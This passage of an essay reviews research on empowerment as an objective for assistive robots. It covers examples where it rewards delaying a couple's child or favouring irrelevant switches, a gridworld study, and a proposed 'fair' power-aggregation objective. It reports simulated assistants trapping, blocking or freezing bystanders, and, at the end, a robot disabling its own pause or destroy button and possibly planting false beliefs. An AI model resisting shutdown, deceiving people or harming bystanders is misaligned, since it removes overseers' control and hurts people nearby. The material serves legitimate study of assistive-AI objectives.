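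If a couple who want a child could choose among 16 vacation destinations before having one and 4 afterwards, their empowerment over vacations would fall from 4 bits to 2. An assistant that manages their money and appointments to maximize this number has a reason to keep delaying the child, because the formula doesn't include their wish for one. The same problem can arise with a robot hand. While the hand is open above three mugs, the user can still pick up any of them, so their empowerment is 1.58 bits. Once it closes on one mug, their empowerment drops to zero if putting the mug down takes longer than the time horizon.

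A longer horizon solves the problem with the mugs, because the user can put one down and take another. It doesn't help when a choice can't easily be undone, such as gluing a joint, signing a contract or having a child.

Defenders of empowerment can reply that effective empowerment depends on what people actually do. If the couple went to the same lake every summer, the other 15 destinations never added to their effective empowerment, so losing them doesn't reduce it. But if they used to travel widely, it falls even if they gave up those trips happily.

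It also assigns little value to helping with a settled preference, because predictable actions carry little information. Suppose someone used to take each of four mugs equally often, but now takes one on 97% of days and each of the others on 1%. The value assigned to clearing the way to the cupboard falls to about an eighth of what it was, although the person may care more about their mug than before.

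*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* explains that if people pursue each goal in a fixed way, the influence they exert can't exceed the uncertainty about which goal they have. With four equally likely goals, that is at most 2 bits, and with one known goal it is zero, with or without help. Any randomness in their behavior can add to the total, so an assistant may gain more from someone who acts indecisively than from someone who has decided. Effective empowerment removes the penalty for losing options that nobody uses, but it doesn't reward the person's commitment to a goal.

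### Six cups and a door

Empowerment counts distinguishable outcomes, so it depends on which differences the designer includes in the state. Suppose a person is in a room with a locked door and six cups on a shelf out of reach. The robot can unlock the door, which lets the person reach the garden in four moves, or it can bring the cups down to a table. The person can then put one cup on any of four marked spots per move, and several cups can share a spot. The table below gives the person's empowerment after each kind of help, counting only the cups' positions and whether the person is in the room or the garden.

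| Horizon | Robot brings the cups | Robot unlocks the door |
|---|---|---|
| 1 move | 4.25 bits | 0 bits |
| 4 moves | 10.90 bits | 1 bit |
| 6 moves | 12 bits | 1 bit |

The robot brings the cups at every horizon, even if the person only wants some fresh air. If a designer left the cups out of the state, the robot would unlock the door at any horizon of four moves or more. But leaving them out means deciding that the arrangement of cups doesn't matter to the person, which is a judgment about their goals.

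Du and colleagues also chose which variables to measure. On the grid they counted the positions of both the person and the blocks, which was presumably harmless because the person couldn't move the blocks. For Lunar Lander they measured only the spread of the craft's final positions. A copilot rewarded for variety in the craft's tilt might have learned something quite different from steady flight.

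*Goal Revelation* proves that the mismatch can be arbitrarily large. In its example, a person has four possible goals and a board with seven switches, and can act three times. One robot makes the switches work but blocks every goal, while the other freezes the switches but lets the person reach any goal.

With the switches working, the person has eight options at each move (flip one of the seven, or none), so three moves allow 8³ = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits. With the goals open, the person can go to one of four goals at the first, second or third move, or to none, which allows 13 histories, or 3.70 bits. A robot that maximizes empowerment therefore chooses the switches, and the person never reaches any goal. Over ten moves the gap widens, with 30 bits for the switches and 5.36 for the goals. The switches also score higher under the original definition of empowerment, which counts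 only final states rather than whole histories, with 6 bits after three moves compared with 2.32 for the goals.

Effective empowerment handles this example well. A person who only tries to reach their goals never touches the switches, so the board adds 0 bits, while access to the goals adds 2. This reverses the ranking without anyone telling the robot which variables matter. But it works only if the person leaves the switches alone, since idle fidgeting would also count as influence.

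But as with the two doors, the measure doesn't depend on whether people get what they want. Consider a drinks machine that delivers the requested tea or coffee 90% of the time and otherwise shows an error. If both drinks are equally likely to be requested, it scores 0.9 bits. Now suppose someone crosses the wires, so the machine swaps tea and coffee but shows an error just as often. *Goal Revelation* shows that the score stays at 0.9 bits while the success rate falls to zero. A real user would soon learn to press the other button, but an assistant that maximizes the score has no reason to fix the wiring.

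These examples are contrived, so the paper also includes a simulation of 1,000 random environments, each with 50 states. Every outcome was a possible goal, so there were no useless switches. In 57.8% of the environments, the state with the most empowerment was also the one whose outcomes were most informative about the person's goal. On average, the most informative state was at the 98th percentile for empowerment. Empowerment is therefore a decent guide when every distinction in the state matters for some goal, but a bad one when most distinctions are irrelevant to any goal.

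### People who need the task finished

A robot that clears a hallway isn't much help to someone who can't walk. Du and colleagues accept that carrying the person may sometimes be more appropriate.

A related limit of the formula is that a person who makes *n* choices among *m* inputs can convey at most *n* log₂ *m* bits, however helpful the robot is. Someone who decides every ten seconds whether to press a single switch has at most 6 bits of empowerment over a minute, while someone who chooses twice a second among four joystick directions and rest has up to 279. A person who can give no input has zero bits in every state, so the bonus is the same whether the robot feeds them or does nothing. The simulated Lunar Lander pilot that gave no input rarely landed, even with a copilot that was also rewarded for landing.

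Empowerment can reward a robot for finishing tasks on request, because the robot is part of the world the person acts on. If pressing a switch makes the robot fetch water, the press conveys one bit. But a switch that turns a lamp on and off also conveys one bit. If the robot can connect only one of these switches, it has to know whether the person needs the water or the lamp more, and empowerment doesn't measure that.

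Du and colleagues suggest that their method could help steady utensils and steer mobility devices. Both uses suit people who can make a movement but can't control it precisely. The people Herlant and colleagues interviewed had trouble with the number of separate movements they had to make, and they would still have to make most of them with a steadier arm.

The limit matters even more when one robot serves several people. If the robot adds up their bits, it can usually raise the total more by helping someone who uses a joystick than someone who uses a single switch.

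### Harm to bystanders

Even a robot with only one user usually works around other people. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* uses a simulation to study how the robot's help affects them. A user, a bystander and an assistant share a five-by-five grid with walls and movable boxes, and the user starts out largely boxed in. The user and the bystander each plan a path to a goal cell, earn a point for reaching it and get a new random goal.

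The assistant learns from either the user's empowerment over three steps or a reward based on the user's goal. The paper calls the second reward goal inference, although its appendix describes an assistant that observes the goal directly. Neither reward includes the bystander. The study counts the bystander as disempowered if their total empowerment over an episode is lower with the trained assistant than with one that acts at random. The table gives the share of layouts in which this happened, out of 100 random layouts for each kind of assistant.

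| What the assistant can do | Rewarded for user's empowerment | Rewarded for user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box on the grid | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The differences between the two rewards are statistically significant only in the last two rows, where the goal-based assistant did far more harm. The harm to bystanders therefore comes from the assistant serving only one person, whether or not it knows that person's goal.

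The researchers also looked at sample episodes from the layouts with the greatest losses. One assistant that could only push boxes moved them toward the bystander's goal, then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. It did this with the empowerment reward but not the goal-based one. Another narrowed a passage with boxes and stood in the gap until the user came that way. An assistant that could move any box left the bystander trapped in a corner because the user's goals never appeared there. The assistant that could freeze the bystander did so repeatedly when they tried to move near the user. The researchers suspect that the goal-based assistant treated the bystander's movements as interference. The empowerment calculation already assumes that the bystander moves at random, so the assistant has less reason to stop them.

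The percentages include any loss, however small, and compare the trained assistant with one that acts at random, not with having no assistant. Random box-moving will sometimes free a trapped bystander, so some of the measured loss is help that the trained assistant failed to give, as in the corner. Although the paper defines its measure as effective empowerment, the published algorithm has everyone move at random, so the results provide little evidence about an assistant trained on what people actually do.

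One remedy is to reward the assistant for the sum of both people's empowerment. The researchers tried this in 110 layouts where people had to pick up a key before entering their goal. An assistant trained on the user's empowerment alone disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. In 52% of those, the joint reward increased the bystander's empowerment, and in the rest it made no significant difference. The bystander also reached more goals, but the user reached significantly fewer. The joint reward weights both people equally, and the researchers give no principle for choosing other weights. The joint reward also requires the assistant to know what actions every bystander can take, which is unrealistic in a crowded place.

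Myers and colleagues warn designers to consider whose empowerment they maximize, because power has been distributed unequally in the past. They add that flipping the sign of the reward would turn the assistant into a tool for handicapping political opponents.

### A measure based on reaching goals

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* proposes a reward that addresses several of these problems together. It develops an approach from Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*. The robot doesn't estimate which goal a person has. For every goal they might have, it asks how likely they would be to reach it if they tried:

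*C*_g(*s*) = 1 if goal *g* holds in state *s*, and otherwise γ × E[*C*_g(*s*′)]

*s*′ is the next state, and γ, slightly below 1, makes later success count for less. If the episode ends without the goal, *C*_g is zero. A person's power is then

*I* = log₂ Σ_g *C*_g(*s*)^ζ

The exponent ζ must be greater than 1, and the paper argues for 2. With ζ = 2, reliable options count for more: one certain goal contributes 1 to the sum, while two goals with a 50% chance each contribute only 0.25 apiece. Someone who can reach any of *k* goals for certain has log₂ *k* bits, as with ordinary empowerment. But the seven switches now add nothing unless some setting of them is a goal.

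The expectation E covers what the person would actually do, including any mistakes. In one of the paper's examples, the robot decides how many options to offer. The person is noisily rational with a rationality index β, so they are less likely to pick the option they want when the robot offers more. The table shows the results for β = 3 and ζ = 2.

| Options offered | Chance of picking the right one | New measure | Ordinary empowerment |
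|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 83% | 1.80 bits | 2.32 bits |
| 19 | 53% | 2.40 bits | 4.25 bits |
| 100 | 17% | 1.51 bits | 6.64 bits |

Ordinary empowerment keeps rising with the number of options, while the new measure peaks at about 19 options. That is still a lot for someone who would choose wrongly almost half the time, so even this measure gives more weight to variety than to accuracy.

In another example, a person gives the robot one of two commands and makes a mistake 10% of the time. If the robot obeys at once, the discounted chance of getting the intended result is 0.89. Asking for confirmation once raises it to 0.96. Asking a second time lowers it slightly, because it adds delay and the person may fail to confirm a correct command.

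To combine people, the proposal uses

*P* = −log₂ Σ_h 2^(−ξ *I*_h)

where *I*_h is the power of person *h*, and ξ, which is positive, sets how strongly the formula protects those with the least. With ξ = 1, two people with 3 bits and 1 bit give a *P* of 0.68, while two people with 2 bits each give 1. A plain sum would rate both cases the same. If a user and a bystander start with 1 bit each, no gain for the user can make up for reducing the bystander to zero. With ξ = 3, even gains for seven other people couldn't. The formula would also lead a robot to favor the person with one switch over the joystick user, if both could gain the same number of bits. Similar formulas then combine power over time and across uncertain outcomes, penalizing temporary losses and gambles.

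### What the fair objective must assume

To compute *C*_g, the robot needs a model of how each person would act in every state for every goal they might have. The paper sketches a model in which people partly follow habits and partly make noisily rational choices, and which includes their beliefs about others and the social norms they follow. Goal-agnostic assistance was supposed to make the user model behind goal inference unnecessary, but this approach needs a richer version of it.

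Errors in the model cause similar problems. If the robot assumes a β of 3 for someone whose β is 1, it offers 19 options when it should offer about 2, and the person picks the right one only 13% of the time.

The robot also needs a set of possible goals. The proposal requires every state to satisfy at least one goal, which prevents large gaps. It acknowledges, however, that the total is distorted when some goals come in many more variants than others. One suggestion is to treat every state as a goal, but the six cups would then supply 4,096 goals, one for each arrangement, and would again outweigh the door.

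A robot with a user model and a set of possible goals needs only a prior to infer the user's goal by Bayes' rule. The proposal avoids this because people's goals change and may be impossible to identify. But it suggests a compromise in which the robot weights each goal by a belief that it updates as it watches the person. The speed of updating would determine whether the robot behaves more like one that empowers the user or one that infers goals. Updating would also let the robot use the evidence that ordinary empowerment ignores.

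The conflict between keeping options open and committing to one becomes milder. If a robot always blocked an irreversible choice, the person could never reach the goal that depends on it, so *A Fair Objective* expects the robot to obey eventually. But delay still keeps the person's options open. The confirmation example doesn't show how long a robot would delay if its objective also included the person's later power, because it assumes the robot's objective includes only their power at that moment.

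So far, Heitzig and Potham have supported the proposal with proofs and small worked examples, leaving experiments to future work. They say only that such an objective might be safer than maximizing a utility function directly. Heitzig also co-wrote *Goal Revelation*, which does not claim that any of the measures it compares is a safe objective by itself.

The 2026 proposal lists several risks of its approach. The robot might give people false beliefs about one another if that helped them coordinate, or rely on a conveniently wrong model of how people behave. It might also resist being switched off. In one simulation, a person has 100 bits of power with the robot running and 90 with it paused. The robot leaves its pause button working only if the probability that the person will press it is below about 1/11 at each opportunity. It disables the button that would destroy it unless the person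 is very unlikely to press that button.
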